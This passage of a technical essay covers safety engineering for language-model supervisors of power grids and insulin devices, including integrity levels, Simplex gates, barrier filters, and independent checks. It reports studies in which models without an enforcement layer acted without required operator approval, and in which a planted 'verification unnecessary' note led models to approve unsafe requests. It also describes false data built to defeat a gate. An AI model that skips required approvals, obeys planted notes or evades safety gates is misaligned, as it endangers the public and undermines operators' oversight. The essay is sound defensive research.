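A language model can also cause harm without proposing an action. Suppose the assistant's shift summary lists a line as back in service when it is still out. The summary is plausible, so the operator relies on it and switches a second line out by hand. In STPA, this is a fault in the feedback to the operator. A gate that checks only the assistant's commands would miss this error, so the summary needs a separate check against measurements.

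The reasons a model gives for a proposal can mislead. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that give testable evidence from accounts that merely rationalise an outcome afterwards. An operator who checks only whether the explanation sounds sensible may approve a dangerous action.

They also warn that errors can accumulate as an agent works through several steps. If the agent takes ten steps to reach a proposal and makes an uncorrected error in one of every thousand steps, about 1% of its proposals will contain an error. An agent that gets a breaker number wrong at step two can treat it as fact by step three. It may also take an irreversible action before it discovers the mistake.

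Some hazards appear only after a delay. In a 2024 paper, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators describe an AI system that analyses maintenance records and recommends less work on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, so the reactor's protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. The AI affects the protection system only indirectly, which TR 5469 calls usage level C.

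STPA is better than HAZOP at finding hazards like these, and a utility should probably use both. But STPA produces no probabilities, and its results depend on the team's imagination. Someone still has to decide how often each hazard can be allowed to occur.

### From a hazard to an integrity level

The company, often with its regulator, decides what risk is tolerable. IEC 61508 then grades safety functions by how rarely they fail. Like earlier editions, the IEC draft of the standard's next edition does not assign an integrity level to any particular function or prescribe a single method for choosing one.

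It has two tables of failure rates. One is for low-demand mode, where a function has to act no more than about once a year and engineers measure the chance that it fails when needed. The other is for high-demand or continuous mode, where they measure dangerous failures per hour. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also separates the modes at once a year. The table below combines the two tables and converts the hourly rates into years.

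| Level | Low demand: chance of failure when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Years between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 11 to 110 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 110 to 1,100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 1,100 to 11,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 11,000 to 110,000 |

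Nobody may claim a failure rate lower than the limits in the bottom row for a single safety system. The drafters consider those limits the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

Layer of protection analysis is usually done under IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for process plants. Suppose the pressure control on a vessel fails once in ten years, and an operator who hears the alarm fails to prevent a rupture one time in ten. Without further protection, the vessel would rupture about once in 100 years. If the company tolerates one rupture in 50,000 years, it needs an automatic shutdown that fails no more than once in 500 demands, which falls within SIL 2.

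A protection layer counts only if it is independent of the initiating event and of the other layers. The operator in this example would not count as a layer if the alarm used the same faulty pressure sensor as the controller.

IEC 61511 also limits what a company can claim for ordinary control equipment not developed to the standard. The company can claim that the equipment reduces risk by at most a factor of ten when it serves as a protection layer. If the equipment's own failure could start a hazardous event, the company must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, however good its record. Both limits are useful precedents for a language model, which is also control software not developed to a safety standard.

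### Why software has no failure rate

The table's figures came from experience with hardware. A relay contact wearing out at an unpredictable moment is a random hardware failure. Engineers can run a thousand relays, count the failures and estimate a rate for the next thousand.

A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures, and TR 5469 states that only changing that cause can eliminate the failure. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February will do so on every computer that runs it, so running a second copy does not protect against the error.

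Systematic failures are a problem for a standard built on failure rates, because their probability "cannot in general be quantified", according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the new software part. The draft still lets a developer treat the target rate as achieved after meeting all the standard's requirements. These include prescribed methods, which become stricter as the required "systematic capability" rises from 1 to 4.

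This convention is reasonable for traditional software because engineers have decades of experience with programs that they carefully specified, reviewed and tested in this way. They have no comparable experience linking these methods to a low error rate in a language model.

A language model's errors are systematic too, even when its answers vary at random. Random sampling determines which answer appears each time, but the tendency to produce bad answers is in the trained network, and every copy shares it.

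Software failures can have a rate because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, but that rate holds only for a particular mix of inputs. A model that is very reliable on quiet days may be much less reliable in an ice storm, when a mistake would do the most damage.

### What the technique tables say about AI

The software part of the current edition (2010) lists techniques in tables and grades each one for every integrity level. The grades are "highly recommended", "recommended", no recommendation either way, and "not recommended". For example, tests that exercise every branch of the code are highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4.

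A developer could run such tests on the software that executes a language model and learn almost nothing about the model's advice. The software performs much the same arithmetic for every question, so a handful of prompts would exercise most of its code. What the model has learned is stored in billions of numbers, and the tables have no equivalent of a branch for them.

The standard's advice against AI at SIL 2 and above comes from a separate table row for artificial intelligence. At SIL 1, the standard is neutral, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. The row concerns AI that corrects faults while a system is running, and its drafters were not thinking of a program that reads an operator's notes.

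"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because a developer may still use the technique after explaining why and agreeing the reasons with the assessor. Few assessors would accept a language model inside a SIL 2 function on those terms, and the rest would be right to refuse. The row does not apply directly to the control-room assistant or the insulin agent as long as both stay outside the safety functions.

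### The third edition

The 2010 edition is still in force. IEC closed the final vote on the new software part and the vote on the general requirements on 13 November 2026, but still lists both as in development (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The new edition adopts the three technology classes from TR 5469. BSI's draft scope for Part 1, released for comment, covers class I software, and class II in combination with the unfinished TS 22440. The draft of Part 3 also names class III, which is hard to reconcile with the Part 1 draft, and refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details. Naming class III probably doesn't create a route to approval, since TR 5469 has no accepted methods for it.

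The new edition seems unlikely to add much of its own on AI. According to IEC's summary of Part 1, its AI requirements cover only the hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. Developers who want a list of approved methods for language models will have to look to TS 22440.

Some of the other changes may matter more. Part 1 has more detailed requirements on the competence of the people involved and the independence of those who check their work, and Part 2 adds requirements on common-cause failures. The software part absorbs an earlier specification on reusing existing software and extends it to the two highest grades of systematic capability. A language model bought from a supplier is existing software, so its developer would at least have to explain why evidence gathered elsewhere applies to the new use.

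### The grid example in numbers

Suppose the utility decides it can tolerate one catastrophic wrong action by the assistant in 10,000 years. This figure and the miss rates below are illustrative. The assistant makes 7,300 proposals a year, or 73 million in 10,000 years. The whole chain of model, gate and operator can therefore let through at most one catastrophic action in 73 million proposals, or about 1.4 in 100 million.

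The model does not have to meet that target alone. Say an independent gate misses 1 in 100 of the catastrophic proposals, and the operator misses 1 in 10 of those that get past the gate. Together they miss 1 in 1,000:

*allowed model rate* = 1.4 in 100 million ÷ (1/100 × 1/10) = 1.4 in 100,000

At that rate, the model can make at most one catastrophic proposal every ten years. If one in a thousand of its proposals is wrong in some way, as in the earlier examples, it meets the target only if at most about 1 in 73 of those wrong proposals would be catastrophic.

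This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. If the proposals that get past the gate are also the most convincing ones, the operator might miss half of them. Together, the two layers would then miss 1 in 200, and the model's allowance would fall to about 2.7 in a million. The gate could also share a fault with the model, which would be worse.

An average failure rate can also obscure failures that are concentrated in rare conditions. Suppose the model makes 1% of its proposals during storms, and 1 in 100 of those is catastrophic, while none of its other proposals are. Its overall rate is then 1 in 10,000, about seven times the allowance, but tests on ordinary days would find no catastrophic proposals.

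The calculation also leaves out omissions and false accounts of the grid, which are not among the 7,300 proposals, so the utility would need separate targets for them. The utility should also consider how many others use the same product, because if a hundred control rooms each met this target, a catastrophic action would happen at one of them about once a century.

The number of users matters even more for the insulin agent. If its maker tolerated one death from a wrong setting per 10,000 patient-years, 10,000 users would mean one death a year. The agent makes 365 adjustments a year for each patient, so the agent and its dose limiter together could fail in about 2.7 of every 10 million adjustments. No operator checks the settings, so if the limiter missed 1 in 100 dangerous settings, the agent could produce one in at most 2.7 of every 100,000 adjustments. Whether one death a year is tolerable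 depends partly on how many of these users would die under their present treatment.

The assistant is allowed one dangerous failure in ten years, which looks like a modest target by the standards of functional safety. It is slightly worse than the weakest SIL 1 rate and within what a company may claim for ordinary control equipment. But IEC 61508 requires evidence for such a claim from operating experience in a similar application, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database, and a new language-model supervisor has none of these. HSE also expects companies to properly manage instrumented safety functions that fall below SIL 1, so this would apply even to a gate with a modest target.

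### The nuclear regulators' position

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) state in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that nobody yet has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. They conclude that it is difficult to rely on such a component for any level of integrity, and that the architecture around it may have to provide that integrity. The paper sets out principles, not requirements or formal guidance.

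The statement is too strong if taken literally, since anyone can count a model's errors on a set of test cases. The regulators seem to mean that nobody can turn such a count into a failure probability that would support a safety claim. They also consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. The progress of language models since 2024 does not by itself provide the missing method, though better evidence might.

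The regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. When failures are serious, the category depends on whether people can verify the output in the time available. The control-room assistant could change category within a single shift, because an operator has time to check a routine switching plan but may not have time to check one during a cascading failure.

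One of the regulators' examples is similar to the grid assistant. A company that operates a nuclear plant wants AI in the control room to help staff make decisions, but no standard specifically covers this use. The regulators would expect the company to find the nearest standards, identify where they don't fit, and cover the remaining risk with other measures, preferably the simplest technology that works. They accept that for some uses the consequences of failure may be too serious to justify AI.

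The regulators point out that decades of work have established what people in control rooms do well and badly. This is a reason to demand a number from the model even though the operator's 1 in 10 is also a guess.

### Assuming that the model fails

If nobody can justify a failure rate for the model, the utility can give the model no credit and require the other layers to meet the target without it. The next table keeps the target of one catastrophic action in 10,000 years and the operator's miss rate of 1 in 10.

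| Assumed rate of catastrophic proposals | Number a year | The gate may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.3 | 1 in 7,300 |
| 1 in 10 | 730 | 1 in 730,000 |
| Every proposal | 7,300 | 1 in 7.3 million |

The last two rows are beyond the 1 in 100,000 limit for a single safety system, which seems to rule this approach out. However, the table treats every miss as a matter of chance, and a gate can miss a dangerous action either because it breaks down or because its rules don't cover the case.

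If the rules cover every dangerous action, the gate that checks the model's proposals lets one through only while it is broken. The risk then depends almost entirely on how often the gate fails, not on how many bad proposals the model makes. One failure in 10,000 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, at the strict end of SIL 3. Conventional equipment can meet this demanding target, even if the model's proposals are always wrong.

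If the rules have a gap, however, better hardware does not help, and a model that makes many bad proposals will sooner make one that the rules wrongly allow. The approach therefore depends on whether engineers can write complete rules. The nuclear regulators make a similar point when they suggest using conventional systems to restrict an AI component's outputs to a safe range.

Complete rules are easiest to write for the insulin agent. A limiter only has to keep the settings within a range the patient can tolerate, though a patient who is ill may need a different range. On the grid, the safety of an action depends on the state of the whole network, so a gate has to simulate the result, and the simulation's accuracy depends on its data. Complete rules are realistic when the agent is limited to a short list of actions, such as small changes in a generator's output, but much less realistic when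 it can operate any breaker in a region.

A hazard analysis that assumes the assistant can fail also has to cover the case where it says nothing. The utility would need to show that its operators can detect and handle an overload without the assistant, which means keeping the existing alarms and enough staff to respond to them. That removes some of the savings that made the assistant attractive, but operators could still use it to find a good plan faster.

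A future edition of IEC 61508 could, by default, give a language-model supervisor no credit for its own reliability and require the analysis to cover omissions and false reports as well as wrong commands. A developer could then earn limited credit with evidence from the same kind of use, up to the ceiling that already applies to ordinary control equipment. For the grid assistant, credit at that ceiling would be just enough to meet the target, provided the gate and the operator perform as assumed.

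## Placing an independent check between the model and the equipment

If nobody can justify a failure rate for the language model, the safety claim has to rest mostly on the gate, the independent check between the model and the equipment. For this reason, in most designs now proposed, the model suggests an action and a simpler component decides whether the equipment carries it out. Engineers can test that component by conventional means. Du and Chan found the same arrangement across driving, robotics and communication networks, and UpDoc's app similarly separates conversation from dosing.

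Independent safety checks are older than language models. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce run-time assurance, in which a verified component overrides an unverified one while the system is running. Here the unverified component was the pilot, but the check would work equally well on a language model because it depends only on where the aircraft is heading.

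### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *S3A* (2012) lists pacemakers and advanced avionics among its uses. It has four parts:

- The untrusted controller does the job well, but nobody has fully verified it.
- The trusted fallback is simpler and keeps the system safe, perhaps inefficiently.
- The monitor checks whether a proposed command would leave the fallback enough room to recover.
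- The switch sends the equipment either the proposed command or the fallback's.

In each control cycle, the untrusted controller proposes a command and the monitor calculates the state it would lead to. If the fallback could keep the system safe from that state, the switch passes the command on. If not, the fallback takes over. Either way, the cycle ends in a state from which the fallback still works, so the same reasoning applies to the next cycle. The untrusted controller could propose the worst possible command every time without causing an accident, provided the monitor, switch and fallback work.

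The monitor has to do more than check that the system is within its limits. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but it can no longer stop. A car that brakes at *a* metres per second squared needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop from speed *v*, so at distance *d* from the wall it can still stop if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

If a vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² and a wall is 36 metres away, the highest safe speed is 24 m/s, or about 86 km/h. The recovery region is the set of speeds and distances from which the vehicle can still stop in time. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the boundary of this region as the condition for switching to the fallback. The monitor checks only once per cycle, so designers commonly shrink the region by the most that the state can change in one cycle, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent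 Systems* (2020).

Insulin delivery also has a recovery region. Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL, which looks normal, but 2 units of insulin have not yet taken effect and each unit lowers glucose by about 40 mg/dL. Glucose will then fall to about 40, which is dangerously low, even if the pump stops immediately. A monitor therefore has to account for the insulin still active in the body as well as the current reading.

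Engineers can calculate the recovery region in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback from each predicted state. Hobbs and colleagues explain that calculating the region in advance tends to be overcautious and becomes impractical for complex systems, while simulation depends on accurate predictions. Simulation is probably the only realistic choice for a transmission grid.

Simulation also lets a system use a fallback that nobody has proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which software checks each fallback plan while the system is running. If a new plan fails the check, the system can use the last one that passed. One case study used neural networks to keep groups of F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. A language model could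 therefore help draft fallback plans, as long as conventional software checks and stores each plan before anyone needs it.

### Control barrier functions

A filter changes a proposed command as little as possible, whereas a switch replaces it completely. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. The filter picks the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

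*dh/dt* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here *dh/dt* is the rate at which *h* would change under the command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so *h* cannot fall and the system cannot leave the safe region. Further inside, *h* may fall, and the larger *h* is, the faster it may fall. If α(*h*) = γ*h* for a positive constant γ, then *h* never drops below *h*(0)e^(−γ*t*), which stays above zero.

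Take a line with a limit of 1,000 megawatts that is carrying *P* megawatts, and let *h* = 1,000 − *P*. The inequality becomes

*dP/dt* ≤ γ(1,000 − *P*)

With γ at 0.1 per minute, the flow may rise by 20 megawatts a minute when the line carries 800 megawatts, by 5 when it carries 950, and not at all when it carries 1,000. If the line carries 950 megawatts and the assistant proposes a generator change that would raise the flow by 12 megawatts a minute, the filter limits the increase to 5.

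This guarantee fails if no available command satisfies the inequality. For example, another line might trip and push the flow to 1,100 megawatts at once. Hobbs and colleagues say the key challenge of the method is finding a large enough region in which a suitable command always exists. A filter also works only on quantities that vary smoothly, such as insulin delivery, where it can halve a change. A breaker is either open or closed, so switching proposals need a gate that accepts or rejects them whole.

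Researchers disagree about whether filters avoid chatter, the rapid alternation between controllers that switching can cause. Hobbs and colleagues write that they do, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chatter as a drawback of filters. Chatter matters less for a supervisor that acts a few times an hour than for a flight controller. Jäger and colleagues also make a criticism of Simplex that is more relevant here, which is that the fallback takes over unnecessarily if engineers draw the recovery region too cautiously. They propose preparing several fallbacks and choosing among them according to the situation, which would suit both a grid in a storm and a patient with flu.

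### The aviation standard

Aviation has a standard for this arrangement, ASTM F3269. The first version, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft and was based on Simplex. It allows several fallbacks for different hazards, such as terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Hobbs and colleagues report that the 2021 version also allows filters. Developers can concentrate their verification on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so an aircraft can be certified even if nobody could verify its main controller to the usual standards.

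NERC's control-room standards have no counterpart to F3269. The main advantage of an independent check on a language model is that engineers would not have to verify the check again each time the supplier changed the model. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller. If the check rejected most of the model's proposals, the fallback would run the system most of the time, which fallbacks are not designed to do.

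### Four rules in a control room

Simplex requires a calculation of whether a state is safe. Software can enforce rules of procedure without one. In the Greek study by Mylonas and colleagues, a layer of ordinary software stands between the language model and the grid tools and enforces four rules:

- Only tools on an approved list can run.
- No request can exceed a fixed number of steps, normally five.
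- No action with side effects runs until an operator approves it.
- Every number in the results shown to the operator comes from the data or the calculations.

Each approval uses a token that works once, covers one tool with one set of inputs, and expires after five minutes, so nobody can reuse an approval for one power line on another. To keep the model from supplying its own numbers, the layer gives each result a label such as F1. The model writes the label in its answer, and the layer fills in the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary instead.

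Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks, including 14 adversarial ones, three times on each of four language models. With the layer in place, none of the 1,416 runs broke a rule. They then removed the layer from one of the models and repeated its 354 runs. All 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without approval, and only 39% of the answers had numbers that the data fully supported. The layer took 12 to 16 milliseconds of the roughly two seconds needed for each request. The comparison leaves little doubt that the compliance came from the layer, but how far the results apply to live operation is a separate question.

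The rules ensure that somebody approved an action, but not that the action is right. In a larger test of one model, three of 60 ordinary approval requests named one line where the task had asked for two. The layer correctly held them for approval, but the four rules would not stop an operator from approving them. The model also chose the wrong data, time or quantity in 11 of 310 analysis runs. In one, it answered a question about wind power with a genuine, correctly labelled number from the solar forecast.

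The actions that needed approval, a simulation of losing a line and two kinds of forecast, were also fairly harmless. An assistant that opens breakers needs these four rules plus a check that calculates how each action would affect the grid.

### Simulating the action first

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a gate that simulates a command's effect on the power network before sending it. The gate accepts only four commands: change a generator's output, open a line, cut some load, or do nothing. It applies the command to a copy of the network's present state and runs a simplified power-flow calculation. It then checks that the network stays connected, that lines and generators stay within their limits, and that the load cut is not too large. If a check fails, the gate sends no command, lists the broken limits and refers the problem to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

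Rafy tested the gate on a standard model network with 14 nodes and 20 lines. A random program stood in for the language model. Rafy set it to propose mostly unsafe actions in 500 of the 1,000 trials, which produced 421 unsafe proposals. A check that each command was correctly formatted let all 421 through, a filter for suspicious text let 210 through, and the gate let none through. The gate took less than half a millisecond in most trials.

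But Rafy used the same network model to decide which actions were unsafe and to run the gate, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the program works as intended. Rafy acknowledges this and ran a second experiment in which the real network differed from the gate's model.

| Difference from the gate's model | Unsafe actions approved: load measurements wrong in either direction | Unsafe actions approved: real line limits lower than recorded |
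|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 5% for loads, 5% for limits | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| Up to 10% for loads, 10% for limits | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 20% for loads, 20% for limits | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Recorded limits that are uniformly too high bias every decision in the same direction, whereas errors in the loads partly cancel out. These limits can be badly wrong. The first of the three Ohio lines to trip in 2003 was at 44% of its rating, so a gate that relied on the rating would have calculated plenty of spare capacity. Utilities can build in a margin for such errors, but no reasonable margin would have covered one that large.

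Rafy's simplified calculation also leaves out voltage, the seconds just after a switching action, cascading failures and sequences of actions. A gate for a real control room would have to account for all of these, or permit so few actions that they wouldn't matter.

### When the gate and the model use the same data

In Rafy's second experiment, the gate's information about the network was wrong by accident. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied the case where the model and the gate both rely on the same corrupted data. Xia simulated a local network with 26 solar installations, where operators received requests to let some installations export more power. Exporting more power raises the voltage nearby, and a request was unsafe if it would push the voltage more than 5% above its nominal value. The study covered 1,654 requests, which Xia deliberately placed close to that limit.

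An ordinary gate that simulated each request approved only 3% of the unsafe requests when the data was clean. Xia then added false readings to the data from the solar installations. The usual statistical checks for bad data rarely caught them, and the gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests.

Xia's alternative reads the voltage at four customer electricity meters near the affected equipment, which report through a different channel. It adds the rise that the request should cause and compares the total with the limit:

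*measured voltage* + *predicted rise* ≤ *limit*

If all four meters pass, the gate makes a quarter or half of the change, checks that the voltage responds as predicted, and only then allows the rest. This gate approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved with false data | Safe requests rejected with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation with bad-data checks | 95% | 3% |
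| The same, with a 0.5% voltage margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% voltage margin | 22% | 100% |
| Ordinary gate that asks the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters and a partial trial | 3.1% | 22% |

Widening the margin worked poorly as a defence because it blocked most legitimate requests before it blocked most dangerous ones. The independent readings also had to be able to overrule the other data. When Xia mixed the same four readings into the general estimate of the network's state, the false data largely outweighed them. When both methods were tuned to reject the same number of safe requests, the mixed version approved 32% of unsafe requests, while the direct comparison approved 8%.

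The study's 22% rejection rate applies only to safe requests within 1% of the limit. Xia reports that the meter check almost never rejects requests further away. If one in ten of the control-room assistant's 20 daily proposals were that close to the limit, the gate would wrongly reject about one every two or three days. Operators could probably tolerate that, but designers should not assume they will. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

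The independent gate also had weaknesses. It approved 20% of the unsafe requests when Xia designed the false data specifically to defeat it, even after Xia had based the prediction on the operator's own commands instead of reported output. Mistakes in the network's records were harder to deal with. If the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the three electrical phases, the gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, partly because the meters, though independent of the solar data, were matched to phases using the same records.

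Xia also let three Claude models handle requests. They often compared the estimate with the meters without being told to, and they caused no violations when given only false data. But when the data also included a note that verification was unnecessary, two of the three approved some unsafe requests. When Xia offered two of the models the gate as an optional tool, they used it in 93% to 100% of cases. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because the gate itself made the remaining errors. A capable model will usually check its work if it has the means, so a compulsory gate matters most in the rare cases when the model would skip the check.

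### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats two protections at once. IEC 61508 addresses it by requiring diversity and independence, and IEC 61511 requires protection layers to be independent for the same reason. Engineers wrote these rules with equipment such as paired pressure sensors in mind. A language model and its gate more often share a database, and a fault there could defeat both.

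The earlier grid calculation assumed that the gate missed 1 in 100 catastrophic proposals. Suppose that 5% of those proposals result from bad data that also misleads the gate, so that it misses all of them. It still misses 1 in 100 of the rest:

*share missed* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

The gate now misses about 1 in 17 catastrophic proposals, and improving its software cannot bring that below 1 in 20. If the operator still misses 1 in 10, the model's allowance falls from 14 catastrophic proposals in a million to about 2.3. A person who looks at the same screens also sees the same bad data.

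| What the model and the gate share | Control-room assistant | Insulin agent | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | A wrong reading makes a loaded line look idle | A faulty sensor reads high, so more insulin looks right | Use a meter on another channel, or a finger-prick test |
| Records | The listed line rating is too high | The listed insulin sensitivity is out of date | Compare predicted and actual responses |
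| Computer | A crash stops the assistant and the gate | The phone that runs both loses power | Run the gate on its own hardware |
| Developer | One team misunderstands a switching rule | One team confuses two units of glucose | Have another team write the gate from the hazard analysis |

Sharing a computer is the easiest of these to overlook. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the untrusted controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the monitor or the fallback, the guarantee no longer holds. *S3A* describes a version that moves both to a separate processor. The insulin agent's dose limiter therefore belongs in the pump, even if the agent runs on a phone or a remote server.

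Software written by separate teams is less independent than one would hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than would be expected by chance. If two teams use the same language model to help write their code, their mistakes may well become more alike.

### When there is no safe state

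Rejecting a bad proposal does not always leave the system safe. A factory robot and most cars can simply stop, but an aeroplane in flight can't. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks that keep an aeroplane flying in a safe circle or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Stopping is also a problem for grids and insulin pumps, because switching off a grid causes the harm its operators want to prevent, and interrupting insulin delivery for long is dangerous.

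The obvious substitute is to leave the settings alone. In Du and Chan's mathematical model, the previous setting stays in force when a call to the language model fails. This works as long as that setting still suits the conditions. Grid demand can change substantially within an hour, and a patient can fall ill overnight, so keeping the last setting needs a time limit. It also doesn't fix an existing overload. If Rafy's gate correctly rejected a bad remedy for an overloaded line, the line would stay overloaded until somebody found a better one.

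### A fallback for the control room

Suppose, for illustration, that a line trips and its neighbour now carries 1,080 megawatts, against a continuous limit of 1,000. The neighbour can carry this load for 15 minutes. Generators can reduce the flow by 10 megawatts a minute, so they need 8 minutes to remove the overload. Cutting off customers takes 2 minutes. The recovery region can therefore be expressed as deadlines. Generators have to start reducing the flow within 7 minutes of the trip to remove the overload in time, and cutting off customers has to start within 13.

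1. Until minute 5, the operator can use a proposal from the assistant, provided it passes the gate.
2. At minute 5, if no approved plan is under way, the operator starts a stored plan that changes generator output. The last workable moment is minute 7, so this leaves 2 minutes in reserve.
3. At minute 11, if the flow is not on course to reach 1,000 megawatts in time, the operator cuts load from a prepared list. The last workable moment is minute 13.
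4. If the line trips anyway, protective relays and any automatic load-cutting schemes act without the control room.

During the assessment that NERC already requires every 30 minutes, conventional software can prepare a stored plan for each likely line loss. It has to test each plan against the grid's current state, since a plan made in the morning could overload other equipment by evening. Grid measurements have to start the timer, because a timer started by the assistant would not run if the assistant failed.

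Cutting load shuts off traffic lights and can leave people without power for medical equipment, but it counts as a fallback because the harm is limited and planned, while a cascade can spread across several states. If nobody trusts the measurements, even this plan is unsafe, and the operators should stop all optional switching and get readings from neighbouring control rooms and substation staff.

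### A fallback for the insulin agent

Suppose a clinician approved an overnight rate of 0.8 units an hour, and the agent has since raised it to 1.0. One evening the agent's new setting fails the gate, and the device must respond in one of three ways.

Stopping the insulin is acceptable for a short time if glucose is low or falling, but not for the whole night. Keeping the rate at 1.0 units per hour is reasonable if it has worked for several nights and nothing has changed, but a change may be the reason the agent failed. Returning to 0.8 gives the patient 1.6 units less over eight hours. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the morning reading would be about 64 mg/dL higher, or less if the pump's own algorithm corrects some of the rise. Most patients could tolerate this for one night, but not for weeks.

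Returning to 0.8 is therefore a sensible default, with three conditions. It must expire after a set time, perhaps 24 hours, after which the patient or clinic must review the settings. It must exempt patients whose condition has changed, because 0.8 may be far too little during an infection and too much after kidney function declines. The pump's low-glucose stop and dose cap must keep working throughout.

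Sometimes no setting will help. The patient with a glucose level of 120 mg/dL and 2 units of insulin still to act needs to eat sugar, and the pump can't provide it. The fallback then has to include a loud alarm with a clear instruction, and a call to another person if the patient doesn't respond.

The device also needs a rule for returning control to the agent. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that hand back control as soon as the monitor no longer detects a problem from latched systems, which wait for a separate condition. The F-16 system is latched only briefly, until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Whatever made the insulin agent propose a bad setting is probably still there the next day, so it should stay locked out until a person has looked at the cause and released the agent.

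### What a standard should require

F3269 is the obvious starting point for a standard covering grids and insulin devices, but the new standard would need stricter requirements for evidence and for fallbacks, since a fallback cannot simply stop these systems.

The gate should control the only path from the model to the equipment and run on separate hardware. The hazard analysis should set the gate's integrity level, which was at the strict end of SIL 3 in the grid example that gave the model no credit. Developers should test the gate against a more detailed simulation than the one it uses, because Rafy's first experiment shows that a perfect score against the gate's own simulation means little. They should report both wrongly approved unsafe actions and wrongly rejected safe ones, since it is easy to reduce either number by letting the other rise.

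To show how independent the gate is, the developer should trace each of its inputs to the source and mark those the model also uses. At least one measurement of each safety-critical quantity should come from a source the model doesn't use, and the gate should be able to block an action based on that measurement alone. The standard should set a maximum age for these readings. On-demand readings from Xia's meters take minutes, which is fine for a planned change but too slow for some emergencies. Testers should deliberately corrupt the shared data and measure how many unsafe actions get past the gate.

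The developer should show that the system can reach the fallback from every state in which the model may act, and should show how long reaching it takes and how long the system can stay there. Where no harmless state exists, the standard should require a written comparison of the harms, approved by someone with the authority to accept them. The utility or clinic should rehearse the fallback regularly with the model switched off.

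Little of this is common practice yet. Al-Refai and colleagues found limited use of formal verification and run-time monitoring in all four fields they surveyed, including power systems. Du and Chan found almost no mathematical proofs of stability for control systems that include a language model.

### When the gate is as hard to build as the supervisor

The case for a gate depends on it being much simpler than the system it checks. Hobbs and colleagues argue that it usually is, because it only has to establish that an action is safe, regardless of cost, comfort or efficiency. Xia's meter check, for example, is one inequality per meter, which an auditor can verify by hand.

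The more authority the model has, the harder its actions are to check. A gate that checks small changes in generator output needs a power-flow calculation. If the model may also switch lines, the gate has to check that the network could survive the next failure after each action, which may take hundreds of simulations but no new methods. If the model plans the recovery from a blackout, each step changes the network for the next one, and a step that is safe when taken may rule out the only good step later. The gate would then have to judge whole plans, which is nearly the same task as making them.

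A gate for the insulin agent can easily check that settings stay within a fixed range. But a range wide enough for a patient with an infection may be too wide for the same patient in good health, and the only sign of the infection may be a message such as "been in bed since yesterday". To understand that message, the gate would need its own language model, which nobody can verify either and which may misread the message in the same way as the agent. A button marked "I am ill" would let the gate get this information using ordinary software, although some patients will forget to press it.

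To decide whether an independent check is worth building, a designer can try to list the conditions for a safe action using only measured quantities and a few facts that people enter in a fixed form. The check is worth building if the list is short and an engineer can test every item. If the list keeps growing, or if an item depends on the model's interpretation of a text, the designer should permit fewer actions or limit the model to recommending actions.

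## Gathering evidence that the model is reliable enough

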